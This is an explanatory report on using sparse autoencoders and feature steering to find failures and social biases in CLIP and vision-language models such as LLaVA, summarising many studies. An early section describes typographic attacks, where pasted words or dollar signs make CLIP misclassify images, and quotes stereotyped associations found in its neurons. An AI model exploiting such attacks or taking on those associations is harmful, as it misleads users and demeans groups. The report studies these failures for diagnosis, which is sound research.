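# Feature steering as a way to find failures and social biases in multimodal models

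## What features and steering are in a multimodal model

Feature steering is a technique from interpretability research, which studies what happens inside neural networks. A researcher finds a pattern of internal activity that represents a concept, such as water or a printed word, makes it stronger or weaker while the network runs, and observes the effect on the output. Multimodal models handle more than one kind of data, here images and text. Steering can help find the cause when such a model describes an object that isn't in the picture or applies a stereotype to a person in it, because the output alone rarely shows why the model made the error.

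The approach goes back to work on CLIP, an image-recognition system that OpenAI announced in January 2021. Two months later, in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined CLIP's neurons, the individual units of the network. For each neuron, they collected the images that activated it most, computed an artificial image that activated it as strongly as possible, and showed CLIP images of English words to see which had an effect. Many neurons responded to a subject in whatever form it appeared. One responded to a photograph of a spider, the printed word "spider" and Spider-Man, in costume or drawn. Neuroscientists had reported similar human neurons in 2005, which responded to photographs and drawings of Halle Berry and to her written name. In a sample of 50 neurons from one late layer of CLIP, Goh and colleagues judged 76% interpretable (the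 true share could be anywhere from 64% to 88%, because the sample was small), 18% a mixture of several things, and 6% opaque.

This breadth was also a weakness. One neuron responded to piggy banks, dollar signs and the words "price" and "cheap". When the researchers put dollar signs on a picture of a dog, CLIP classified it as a piggy bank. They called this a typographic attack, and it can be done with pen and paper. To measure it, they pasted a word in eight fixed places on 1,000 test photographs, which altered 7 to 8% of the pixels. "Trash" changed the top answer to "waste container" in 95.4% of cases, and a string of dollar signs changed it to "piggy bank" in 36.4%. They found some of the attack words by brute-force search through the class names, but they found "trash" and the dollar signs by examining the neurons, which pointed to these specific errors before anyone had provoked them.

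Some of the neurons also had offensive associations. One responded to pictures of the words "Terrorism", "Attack" and "Horror", and also to "Islam", "Allah" and "Muslim". To check that this association was not limited to one neuron, Goh and colleagues compared CLIP's whole internal response to a picture of the word "Terrorist" with its response to other words. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. "Muslims" scored 0.52, the highest of any word that did not contain "terror". A neuron for illegal immigration responded to Latin America. OpenAI's announcement of the study also reported a neuron that responded to both dark-skinned people and gorillas.

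None of this proves biased behaviour. CLIP also had a neuron for hateful content, and Goh and colleagues pointed out that such a neuron might help it match a hateful picture with a caption that refutes it. To know what a neuron does, one has to trace its effect on the output. They did some of this for emotions by estimating which image neurons contribute to a sentence such as "I feel confident". A neuron for overweight people contributed to "confident", and one for Asian culture to "pressured". Because the estimate relied on simplifications, they tested it by steering single neurons. They gave CLIP a blank image, artificially raised the activation of the neuron with the largest estimated contribution, and confirmed that the emotion word's score went up. They tested only the top neuron for each word, so the check may not cover the sensitive associations.

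Fortune (2021) reported the hope that companies could one day use such methods to learn when a system is likely to fail or show bias. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) applied the idea to a captioning model, where changing certain neurons removed concepts from its captions.

### CLIP and vision-language models

CLIP consists of two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and a text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Training, as *Generative Models* (2026) describes it, takes a batch of N images with their N captions, computes the similarity of every image to every caption, and adjusts both encoders so that the matching pairs score high and the rest score low. The measure is cosine similarity:

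$$\mathrm{sim}(I,t)=\frac{\langle M_{\text{image}}(I),\,M_{\text{text}}(t)\rangle}{\|M_{\text{image}}(I)\|\,\|M_{\text{text}}(t)\|}$$

Here $I$ is the image, $t$ the caption, and $M$ the encoder for each. CLIP learns only which captions go with which images, without separate labels for objects such as dogs. Captions on the internet also contain references to brands and politicians, as well as prejudices, so CLIP can learn these too.

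To classify a picture, one writes a caption for each candidate class, such as "a photo of a tabby cat", and picks the class whose caption vector is most similar to the image vector. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no training examples for those classes. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, turns the similarities into probabilities by scaling them and applying a softmax, a function that makes scores positive and makes them sum to one.

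The 2021 neuron study used a version of CLIP with an older type of image network. Most later work uses a vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector, or token. An extra token, the class token, collects information for the final output. The tokens pass through a stack of layers, and each layer updates all of them. Researchers read and alter the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes along the way.

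A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and a text and writes text in reply. Many VLMs use CLIP's image encoder. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced LLaVA, a simple example that is often used in steering experiments. In LLaVA, CLIP's encoder produces one vector per image patch. A projection (a single matrix in the first version, a small network in later ones) converts each vector into an image token, a vector of the size that the language model uses for words. The language model receives the image tokens in one sequence with the tokens of its instructions and the user's question, then writes the answer. Other VLMs connect the image encoder and the language model in more elaborate ways, but the two parts do much the same jobs.

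A wrong answer from LLaVA could start in the vision encoder, the language model, or the projection between them. According to *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025), the first stage of training adjusts only the projection, and the second adjusts the projection and the language model. Neither stage changes the vision encoder, so it keeps any association that CLIP learned from internet captions. The language model has other associations from its own training text.

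Text and images seem to activate some of the same features inside a multimodal model. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) asked LLaVA to define a concept, such as a clock, without showing it an image, then had it describe a picture of one. For nearly all the concepts they examined, many of the same features were active both times. They call this observation qualitative and say it needs validation.

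### From neurons to features

Nearly a fifth of the neurons in the 2021 sample were polysemantic, meaning that each responded to several concepts. Some of these combinations seem to come from similar spelling, such as a neuron for Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. Another neuron responded to actors and velociraptors. Some concepts, on the other hand, have no neuron of their own. CLIP can often identify a photograph as being from San Francisco, and sometimes identify the neighbourhood, but OpenAI's researchers never found a San Francisco neuron. They suspected that the information was represented as a direction across many neurons, or in some more complicated way.

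The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis. A network has to represent far more concepts than it has neurons, so it encodes each concept as a combination of neurons, and each neuron takes part in many combinations. The activations of a layer with 768 neurons form a point in a 768-dimensional space, with one axis per neuron. A concept is a direction in that space, which need not lie along an axis. This report calls such a direction a feature.

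Polysemantic neurons make debugging harder. If someone turns down the actor-and-velociraptor neuron and the answer changes, it is unclear which of the two concepts mattered.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that recovers candidate features from recorded activations, without a list of concepts to look for. It has two parts. The encoder takes an activation $x$ and computes a long list of feature strengths $f$. The decoder rebuilds the activation from that list. In the basic version that Olson and colleagues set out, with the strengths written as $f$, this is:

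$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,f+b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrices $W$ and the constants $b$ are what the SAE learns, and $\hat{x}$ is its reconstruction of $x$. If accurate reconstruction were the only goal, the SAE could spread every concept over thousands of strengths and nothing would be gained. So training also needs a rule that keeps most of the strengths at zero. The L1 penalty is one such rule. It adds the total strength of all features to the quantity that training minimises:

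$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\lambda\sum_j |f_j|$$

The first term measures reconstruction error, and the second penalizes feature strength, which favors a few well-chosen features over many vague ones. A larger $\lambda$ means fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Instead of using this penalty, TopK SAEs keep the $k$ largest strengths and set the rest to zero, which fixes the number of active features in advance.

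With either rule, the result is a way of writing the activation as a sum:

$$x=\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j+b+\varepsilon(x)$$

Each $d_j$ is the direction of one feature, and $f_j(x)$ is its strength on this input. The bias $b$ is the same for every input, and the error $\varepsilon(x)$ is what the SAE does not reproduce. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) expanded CLIP's 768 numbers into 49,152 features. It found 300 to 700 features active on a typical image patch, which is less sparse than the 20 to 50 active on a word in the language model GPT-2.

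The error term can be large. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), SAEs captured 66.8% of the variation in CLIP's activations when they allowed 20 active features, and 74.9% when they allowed 50. Anyone who looks only at the features will miss a concept that is in the remainder.

The same study tested how well an SAE separates concepts by scoring each unit on how similar the images that activate it are to one another. The best of CLIP's own neurons scored 0.01, while the best SAE features scored between 0.57 and 1.00, even when the SAE had no more features than the layer had neurons. Part of this gap probably comes from how the score is calculated. It rescales every unit's activations to run from 0 to 1, so an ordinary neuron with a middling value on every image counts as responding to all of them, while an SAE feature is zero for most images.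 That may be one reason the 0.01 is so hard to reconcile with the 76% from 2021, which came from human judgement of a different kind of network. Still, when people compared the top images of two units and chose the set that looked more like a single subject, they agreed with the score 79.0% of the time.

### Steering, and what debugging means

Feature steering means changing one of the strengths $f_j$ while the model runs and letting the rest of the computation continue from the altered activation. One can raise the strength, hold it at a fixed value or set it to zero.

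A made-up layer of three neurons illustrates the arithmetic. Suppose the feature "bird" has the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the feature "water" has the direction (0, 0.6, 0.8). A photograph of a sparrow by a puddle gives "bird" a strength of 2 and "water" a strength of 0.5. The bias is zero and the error is (0.1, 0, −0.1), so the activation is (1.3, 1.9, 0.3). Suppose also that the model's score for "landbird" is the first number and its score for "waterbird" is the average of the other two. The model answers "landbird", because that score is 1.3 and the waterbird score is 1.1. Raising "water" from 0.5 to 3 adds 2.5 times its direction, which is (0, 1.5, 2.0), and the activation becomes (1.3, 3.4, 2.3). The landbird score is still 1.3, but the waterbird score rises to 2.85, so the answer changes to "waterbird". Strengthening only the second neuron would be a different experiment, because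 that neuron is part of the direction for "bird" as well as the one for "water".

In a real VLM, the steps are the same with more numbers. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* placed an SAE between LLaVA's vision encoder and the rest of the model, then steered its features without changing the language model. In one test, the researchers gave LLaVA a plain white image and asked for a short love poem. As they raised a feature for pencils, the poem mentioned pencils more and more, until it was only about pencils. In another, LLaVA described a photograph of knives and strawberries on a cutting board. As the researchers pushed the knife feature below zero, LLaVA first called the knives wooden utensils and then left them out, but still described the strawberries and the board correctly.

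Many features do far less than this. Joseph and colleagues increased 12,000 CLIP features one at a time and measured how the probabilities of 5,000 vocabulary words changed. Only 1,322 features had an effect concentrated enough to pass their threshold, and about 100 of those sent all the probability to a single concept. The features below the threshold may not affect the output, may work only in combination, or may represent something the vocabulary has no word for. Single neurons can be steered too, but they gave access to only about 50 of the 5,000 concepts, compared with about 550 for features.

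The pencil poem shows that a feature can change the output, but it does not explain a mistake, since LLaVA had made none. Debugging starts from a wrong answer and tries to find the internal concept that caused it. If the sparrow in the toy model now stands in a pond, "water" has a strength of 3 without any interference, and the model answers "waterbird". Setting "water" to zero lowers the waterbird score from 2.85 to 0.75, below the landbird score of 1.3. A possible explanation is that the model classified the bird by its background. This can be tested, because the model should then also misclassify other land birds in front of water.

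Correcting the output is different from diagnosing the failure. Adding 2 to the first neuron would also change the answer to "landbird", by 3.3 to 2.85. But water would influence the answer as much as before, and the model would again classify a sparrow in front of a lake, with "water" at 4, as a waterbird. This kind of correction can raise a model's accuracy without anyone learning why it failed. A diagnosis can also be right and useful even if nobody steers the deployed model, because it may lead developers to re-examine the training data or users to avoid a certain kind of picture.

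## Choosing where to read the model and obtaining labelled features

The sparrow example used a single layer and two features that already had names. LLaVA-NeXT-8B, a later version of LLaVA that appears in much of this work, passes an image through 24 layers of CLIP's encoder, then the projection, then 32 layers of the language model. To debug it, a researcher must choose which layer's activations to record, obtain an SAE for that layer, and work out what its thousands of features represent, since they are only numbered after training.

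### Where to read

The vision encoder shows what the model picked up from the image. In LLaVA, the encoder never receives the question, so the question's wording can't be what activates a wheelchair feature there. In *VisualScratchpad*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2026) present an interactive tool that displays the active features while a VLM answers. They chose to read the encoder because, they argue, activations inside the language model are harder to interpret as visual evidence after the projection and the exchange of information between words and image have altered them.

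The drawback is that the encoder's features don't show how the language model uses them. The language model may ignore a strongly active feature or combine it with something it learned from text. VisualScratchpad estimates which encoder features matter for each word of the answer, but Lim and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't capture how the language model transforms the image tokens.

The encoder's layers also differ in what their features represent. Lim and colleagues trained SAEs on six of the 24 layers and found colours, positions and simple textures in the early ones, objects in the middle ones, and whole scenes in the late ones. They used layer 18 for debugging because its features matched objects well, but other errors might need a different layer. Joseph and colleagues went through all 12 layers of a smaller CLIP encoder and switched off the features linked to a misleading cue.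 This worked best at layers 7 and 8 for blond hair and at layer 2 for land and water backgrounds. They suspect that a diffuse cue such as a background is easier to isolate early, before later layers mix it with other information. The evidence for this is thin, because the gain at layer 2 was only about two percentage points and the best layer for backgrounds moved to 5 when they allowed some loss of accuracy on other images.

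Inside the language model, a feature can represent the model's interpretation of the image. In *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) read features from layer 25 of LLaVA-NeXT-8B's language model. One feature was active on pictures of eating and also on the printed word "hungry". When they clamped it to a high value and asked for a story about Alice and Bob, the story became one about greed. The link from eating to greed probably comes from language, so someone who looked only at the vision encoder might miss it. But simple visual features are still common at this depth. In a picture of a joyful scene, the feature for happiness was only the 78th most active.

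Another disadvantage of a late layer is that the model may have finished using the image tokens by then. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) studied LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a version with a different language model. They trained a simple classifier on the average image token at various layers, and it could identify the object in the picture throughout the model. But when they steered the image tokens towards a different object, the effect on the answer weakened with depth. They also tried setting all image tokens to zero at a single layer. This ruined the description when done in early layers, but hardly affected its coherence after layer 12. Coherence here means how well-formed the text was, as judged by another language model, so this test alone doesn't prove that the descriptions stayed accurate. Together with the weaker steering, it suggests that the model has copied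 most of the image information it uses into the text tokens by about layer 12. A feature at layer 25 could then correctly indicate a dog but have no influence on the answer.

This may help explain a disappointing result at layer 25. Zhang and colleagues gave the model a white image, asked what it could see, and clamped 100 object features one at a time. Only 11 changed the answer.

The third place to read is CLIP's final embedding, the vector it compares with captions. Text and images share this space, so you can name a feature by finding the words whose vectors lie closest to its direction. Joseph and colleagues mention earlier work that labelled features with CLIP in this way. The final embedding is the natural choice for explaining why CLIP put a picture in the wrong class. It doesn't show where in the picture a concept appeared, because it summarises the whole image in one vector. It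 is also a poor guide to LLaVA's mistakes, since LLaVA takes its image tokens from the encoder's second-to-last layer and never uses the final embedding.

Reading features in both the vision encoder and the language model can help locate the source of an error. Suppose a VLM describes a boat in a picture of a harbour that has none. If a boat feature is already active in the encoder, the model misperceived something in the image. If one appears only in the language model, the boat more likely came from the question or from a learned association between boats and harbours. Neither conclusion is certain, because an SAE can miss a concept.

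### Training an SAE

The training procedure is much the same wherever the SAE is placed. The researcher freezes the model, runs a large set of images through it (with text, if the chosen layer is in the language model), records the activations at that layer, and trains the SAE on them.

Zhang and colleagues trained their SAE on about 779,000 samples from LLaVA-NeXT's instruction-tuning data, with images and text formatted exactly as in that training. The SAE has 2<sup>17</sup>, or 131,072, features and keeps the 256 strongest on each token. They chose a large number of features hoping for narrower, more informative ones. Doubling the number to 2<sup>18</sup> didn't reduce the training error any further. They also added a term to the training objective to discourage dead features, which never become active.

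For VisualScratchpad, Lim and colleagues expanded the encoder's 1,024 numbers per patch into 32,768 features with an L1 penalty. They trained for two million steps on ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 object classes.

| Study | Where it reads | Features | Active per token | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | LLaVA-NeXT-8B, language model, layer 25 | 131,072 | at most 256 | 779,000 instruction samples |
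| Lim and colleagues | CLIP (large), encoder, mainly layer 18 | 32,768 | varies | ImageNet-1K |
| Joseph and colleagues | CLIP (small), every encoder layer | 49,152 | varies, or 64 to 256 | ImageNet-1K |
| Rajaram and colleagues | LLaVA-NeXT-7B, language model, layers 8 to 24 | about 32,000 | 5 on average | 1.2 million captioned images |

The training data limits which features the SAE can learn. ImageNet contains many dog breeds but few street signs or office scenes, so an SAE trained on it may have no good feature for whatever caused an error. Joseph and colleagues therefore trained additional SAEs on photographs of celebrities and of birds to get more features relevant to tasks involving those subjects.

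Before relying on an SAE, one should check that the model still works when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation. Rajaram and colleagues did this on three sets of questions about images. When they replaced activations only at the image tokens, accuracy dropped slightly. When they also replaced those at the text tokens, accuracy fell almost to chance and the model no longer gave coherent answers. They attributed this to the training data, which consisted mostly of captions with simple instructions, while the test used complex multiple-choice questions. Any steering experiment on the text tokens with that SAE would have started with a model that was already failing.

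The number of active features affects how much work the diagnosis takes. Joseph and colleagues found an average of 300 to 700 per image patch, compared with 20 to 50 per word in GPT-2, but patches vary widely. Those in the centre of the picture have more active features than those at the edge, right up to the last layer. The class token starts with about as few as a word and gains more around layers 6 and 7. The patch and word figures come from different models with separately trained SAEs, so they don't show that a patch is inherently ten times as complicated as a word. Rajaram and colleagues' SAE had an average of five active features on a mixture of image and text tokens, so the count clearly depends a great deal on the settings. Even so, the total for an image is large. With 256 features on each of the 576 patches in LLaVA-NeXT's basic view of an image, a single picture can produce 147,456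 activations, far more than anyone can look through.

### Reusing SAEs trained on text

Training an SAE for a large model takes a lot of compute, but SAEs already exist for many language models. Since most VLMs started as a text-only language model, one shortcut is to apply that language model's SAE to the VLM. Its features come with labels from text, but it is an open question whether they keep the same meaning on image tokens.

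Chen, Gallifant and colleagues tried this on a LLaVA model built from Google's language model Gemma 2B, in an Alignment Forum post that they describe as work in progress. They used SAEs with 16,384 features, trained on Gemma's text activations, and gave the VLM 100 pictures from each of 100 classes. At the first layer, the feature that the most dolphin pictures shared was labelled as cooking recipes and server deployment. At layer 10, the most shared feature was labelled as underwater animals and marine research, and 88 of the 100 pictures shared it. Other labels did not fit the pictures. At layer 12, 89 of the 100 pictures of clouds activated a feature labelled as cloud computing. The feature may represent the word "cloud", with a label that reflects the texts where the word appears most often.

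Chen and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise the 100 classes from these features. Layer 10 did better than layers 6 and 17. They report that it nearly matched LLaVA's own vision encoder, which scored 0.85 out of 1, but they don't give layer 10's exact score. This shows that the text features retain information about the image. It is weaker evidence that the labels are accurate, because a classifier can use the feature labelled "cloud computing" to recognise clouds.

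Steering is a harder test, and its results conflict. In *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) steered PaliGemma 2, a family of VLMs built from Gemma 2, with features from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the text-only Gemma 2. They showed the 10-billion-parameter version a plain yellow-orange image and added the text feature for "red" to its image tokens at layer 20. As they increased the strength, the model's most likely colour word changed from yellow-orange to orange and, beyond a strength of 75, to red.

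They then tried to improve the models' answers. For a skill such as counting, they collected sentences with a relevant word marked in each, found the features most active on those words, had another language model discard the irrelevant ones, and averaged the rest into one direction. Fewer than ten features per layer were relevant to each skill. In the 3-billion-parameter model, adding the direction for spatial relations to the image tokens raised accuracy on spatial questions from 76.0% to 78.7%, and adding it to the text tokens raised accuracy to 82.0%. The 10-billion-parameter model gained nothing on those questions and at most 0.7 points on counting. All these scores are multiples of two thirds of a point, which suggests a test of about 150 questions. The largest gain would then be nine more correct answers. Because that gain came from steering the text tokens, it is little evidence about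 whether text features work on image tokens.

Rajaram and colleagues found no such transfer. They built directions for pairs of object classes from the language model's representations of the class names, and tried to make LLaVA-NeXT-7B describe one object as the other. These directions worked no better than random ones on image tokens, but directions computed from photographs did work. When people examined samples of SAE features at five layers, the share with the same meaning in text and images grew with depth. Rajaram and colleagues suggest that the text-derived directions failed because image tokens come to resemble text only in later layers, after the model has stopped using them.

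The two results may be compatible, because Gan and colleagues shifted a colour by a small step in a different model, while Rajaram and colleagues tried to replace a whole object. The overlap that Olson and colleagues observed between text and image features in LLaVA is consistent with either result, since a shared feature can be active without having an effect. A text-trained SAE is therefore an easy way to get suggestions about what the model represents, but each suggestion needs to be checked on images before it is used in a diagnosis.

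### The MonoSemanticity score

It makes sense to give a feature a name only if it stands for one thing. The MonoSemanticity score, by which *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* rated SAE features far above CLIP's own neurons, measures this in three steps:

1. A separate image model, DINOv2, turns each image in a large and varied set into a vector, and $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity between images $n$ and $m$.
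2. For feature $k$, the activation on each image is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, giving $\tilde a_n$.
3. The score is the average similarity over all pairs of different images, where each pair counts in proportion to how strongly both images activate the feature:

$$\mathrm{MS}^k=\frac{\sum_{n\neq m}\tilde a_n\,\tilde a_m\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n\neq m}\tilde a_n\,\tilde a_m}$$

The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead. The version above follows the paper's description of the score as a weighted average. With the printed formula, a feature that is inactive on most images couldn't score near 1.

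Suppose two photographs of koalas have a similarity of 0.9, and a photograph of a bus has a similarity of 0.1 to each of them. A feature with activations of 1 and 0.8 on the koalas and 0 on the bus scores 0.9, because the koalas are the only pair in which both images activate it. A feature with activations of 1 on the first koala, 0 on the second and 0.8 on the bus scores 0.1.

In the user study behind the score, people's choices matched it 93.5% of the time when two units' scores were 0.8 to 0.9 apart, but only 55.7% of the time when they were less than 0.1 apart. The score can therefore separate clear features from muddled ones, but small differences are weak evidence that one feature is clearer than another.

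The score can also help in choosing an SAE. The best features scored higher in wider SAEs, reaching 1.00 at 64 times the original width. But scores across all features improved only up to four times the width and then declined, so the widest SAEs have excellent features among many poor ones. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested groups of features so that the first group must give a rough reconstruction without the others, mostly had higher top scores than ordinary SAEs of the same width, but their reconstructions were slightly worse.

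A high score doesn't guarantee a useful concept, since a feature active on just two nearly identical photographs would score close to 1. Useful concepts can also score low, because DINOv2 measures visual similarity. The 2021 spider neuron probably would, because the images that activate it look so different, although a person can name its subject at once. The abstract features that matter most for social bias could score low for the same reason. Rajaram and colleagues' human raters, who examined features inside the language model, found SAE features only slightly easier to interpret than ordinary neurons, a far smaller gap than this score shows for CLIP.

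### Labelling from top images

People can name a few dozen features by looking at the images that activate them, but not 131,072. Zhang and colleagues automated the job as follows:

1. They ran 46,684 images through LLaVA-NeXT-8B and recorded the strength of each feature on each of the 576 patches. For each feature, they averaged over the patches and kept the five images with the highest average.
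2. In those five images, they left the patches that activated the feature most visible and blacked out the rest.
3. They gave the masked images to a larger VLM, LLaVA-OneVision-72B, and asked what the visible parts had in common. If it found no pattern, it was to reply that it couldn't produce an explanation.
4. A small language model shortened the reply, for example from a sentence about a feature that activates on train tracks to "train tracks".

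To score a label, they gave its short version to a segmentation system, which marks the part of an image that matches a phrase. The score was the intersection over union, which is the overlap between the marked area and the area where the feature was active, divided by the total area they cover. If a feature is active on 30 patches, the system marks 40, and 20 are in both, the total is 50 patches and the score is 0.4.

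On a subset of 5,000 features, the average overlap was 0.20, compared with 0.005 for random images. Materials scored highest, at 0.39, and colours lowest, at 0.10. The random figure is easy to beat because a sparse feature is hardly active on five random images, so there is almost nothing to overlap with. A stricter comparison would keep the top images but use another feature's label. An overlap of 0.20 is also low in absolute terms, though Zhang and colleagues show examples where the label was accurate but the outlines didn't match.

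They also checked directly whether the labels fitted the active regions. GPT-4o gave 600 labels an average score of 0.89, while two human experts gave 60 labels an average of 0.75. The human score was 0.95 for materials but only 0.60 in the two weakest categories. If the human figure is right, about one label in four is wrong, and GPT-4o missed more than half of those errors.

In a smaller test with 100 features, Zhang and colleagues found overlaps of 0.30, 0.31 and 0.40 at layers 8, 25 and 32, respectively. The last layer had the best-fitting labels, but Rajaram and colleagues' results suggest that steering the image tokens there would have very little effect.

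### Labelling by steering

A label based on top images describes when a feature is active, which may differ from what the feature does to the answer. It can also pick up whatever else tends to be in those images. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, proposed a method that needs no images of the concept at all. They give a VLM a white image and add the feature's direction $d_i$, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, to the activation $h$ of every patch at one layer of the vision encoder:

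$$h \leftarrow h+\alpha\, d_i$$

They then ask the VLM what it sees and use its answer as the label. They chose $\alpha$ by testing values on 500 features. The method takes one run of the model per feature. Random directions of the same length gave much worse labels, so the labels don't just come from the prompt.

The hybrid version uses the top five images in place of the white one and adds the feature's direction to them as well. Ferrando and colleagues compared the three methods on the encoders of two VLMs, Gemma 3 and InternVL3-14B, with the same VLM writing the labels each time. Besides overlap, they used a test that checks whether the label predicts the feature's behaviour. An image generator draws pictures from the label, and the score is the probability that such a picture activates the feature more strongly than a random photograph does. A useless label would score 0.5. The results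 for a middle layer of Gemma 3's encoder were:

| Method | Overlap | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Steering on a white image | 0.211 | 0.675 |
| Top images, inactive parts masked | 0.211 | 0.723 |
| Top images, active parts highlighted | 0.198 | 0.791 |
| Hybrid, masked | 0.216 | 0.788 |
| Hybrid, highlighted | 0.203 | 0.838 |

Steering alone matches the top-image method on overlap but is clearly worse at predicting what activates the feature. The hybrid is the best of the three at predicting activation, in both models. Labels from steering also improved as Ferrando and colleagues increased the language model from 4 to 27 billion parameters. When steering and top images independently produced similar labels, the top-image label was usually more reliable.

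Steered labels are most useful where context misleads labelling from top images. One feature's top images showed birds in trees and produced the label "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", but steering the same feature produced a description of thin, intertwined branches with small berries. Ferrando and colleagues looked at the 300 features where the overlap scores of the two methods differed most. For each VLM, 125 of these features got a background label from steering but an animal label from the highlighted top images. (Their table gives 47.7% for Gemma 3, but 125 of 300 is 41.7%.) These were the most extreme cases, so the rate among all features must be lower. Masking the inactive parts of the images reduced the number of these mismatches to 23 for Gemma 3 and 19 for InternVL3, while the hybrid with highlighted images still had 116 and 117.

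This kind of mistake is serious in debugging. Someone investigating why a model confuses two kinds of bird might switch off a feature labelled "bird", see the answer change, and conclude that the model had relied on the bird, when the feature actually represented branches. Masking makes this mistake less likely, but its labels predict the feature's activity less accurately.

When steering is used to label a feature, the language model describes the feature in its own words and may add its own associations. Its description of a white image may also be a poor guide to what the feature does in a crowded photograph. Some features get no good label from any method. Even when Ferrando and colleagues picked the best of the three labels for each feature, only about 5,000 of the 7,690 features in the Gemma 3 SAE that were ever active had a label that passed their minimum scores for overlap and generated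 pictures. The remaining third may include the cause of an error, which a search by name would not find.

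## Finding the features behind an error

Missing and mistaken labels matter less if a researcher first narrows down the features by how they behave, then tries to name the few that are left. Depending on the method, this requires a hypothesis and labelled images, a single wrong answer, or an earlier version of the model. All of these methods identify features that may have caused the error, but showing that a feature did cause it takes a further experiment.

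### Contrast between groups

Suppose someone suspects that CLIP classifies birds by their background. The simplest approach is to compare each feature's average activation on pictures with water and pictures without it. Joseph and colleagues select the features at layer $l$ as follows:

$$F^l=\left\{\,j \;\middle|\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_A}[f^l_j(x)] > \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\bar A}}[f^l_j(x)]+\tau\right\}$$

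$D_A$ is the set of training images that contain the suspected cause $A$, and $D_{\bar A}$ is the set of images without it. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over a set. The list includes each feature whose average over $D_A$ exceeds its average over $D_{\bar A}$ by more than the threshold $\tau$.

Here is an example with invented numbers, for 100 pictures with water and 100 without:

| Feature | Average with water | Average without | Difference |
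|---|---|---|---|
| Water surface | 1.80 | 0.20 | 1.60 |
| Duck bill | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Reeds | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Sky | 1.20 | 1.15 | 0.05 |

With $\tau$ at 1, only the water surface remains. At 0.5 the list also includes the duck bill, and at 0.2 the reeds.

The duck-bill feature is on the list even though it has nothing to do with the background, because 90 of the pictures with water show ducks, compared with 10 of the pictures without it, and the feature has a strength of 1 on every duck. This problem is inherent to spurious correlations, where the cause of the error by definition tends to appear together with the class. Comparing ducks on water with ducks on land would reduce the feature's difference to zero. Joseph and colleagues had a cleaner contrast for typographic attacks, because they could compare each picture with a copy that had a word written on it.

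To choose $\tau$, they tried values from 0.000001 to 1 at each layer. For each value, they set all the selected features to zero and measured CLIP's accuracy on validation images separate from the final test. They measured both overall accuracy and worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst, such as land birds in front of water. Under a strict rule, they chose the threshold that was best for both. Under a relaxed rule, they gave priority to the worst group and let accuracy in the other groups fall by up to 4%. In the invented example, removing the duck bill would probably make CLIP worse at recognising ducks, so the best threshold under the strict rule would be 1. No threshold can select the reeds without also selecting the duck bill, because the reeds have the smaller difference.

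Joseph and colleagues also ablated randomly chosen features to check that any improvement came from the selection. The tuning uses the effect on the output, so the final list of features depends on more than activation, and the validation images need labels for both the class and the suspected cause.

For written words, they also added every feature whose direction had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with a feature already selected, to catch any that the threshold might have missed. This criterion is loose, although random directions in CLIP's 768-dimensional space typically have a similarity of only about ±0.04. With $\tau$ at 1, the extended list contained 495 of the 49,152 features. It can be useful for suppressing written words, but it is too long to explain any particular mistake.

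The contrast can only find causes that someone has thought of and labelled. It also favours features with large activations, since $\tau$ is an absolute difference. A weakly active feature could strongly influence the answer without reaching the threshold.

### Attention weighting for a single answer

With only one wrong answer, there are no groups to compare. Listing the most active features helps little, because most of them describe parts of the picture that are irrelevant to the question. VisualScratchpad, a tool by Lim and colleagues, uses the model's attention to rank the features separately for each word of the answer.

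Attention is the mechanism by which one token takes in information from others. For each word, the language model computes a weight for every image patch, and a larger weight means that the word takes more from that patch. The model does this many times over, in every layer and in several parallel units called attention heads. Lim and colleagues average all these weights into a single weight $a_{t,p}$ for word $t$ and patch $p$. The score of feature $j$ for that word is then:

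$$s_j(t)=\sum_p a_{t,p}\,f_j(p)$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a sky feature has a strength of 1 on 300 of the 576 patches and a glove feature has a strength of 3 on 10 patches. Averaged over the whole picture, the sky feature scores 0.52 and the glove feature 0.05. If 60% of the attention from the word "hand" goes to the glove patches and 10% to the sky patches, the attention-weighted scores are 1.8 for the glove feature and 0.1 for the sky feature.

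The tool discards the 2% of features with the highest average activation and the 2% that are active most often, because such features often respond to a mixture of things. It then keeps the 20 highest-scoring features for each word and combines the lists. A 30-word answer produces between 20 and 600 features, depending on how much the lists overlap. The tool displays them in a heatmap with a row for each word and a column for each feature. It rescales each column and groups features that rise and fall together across the words.

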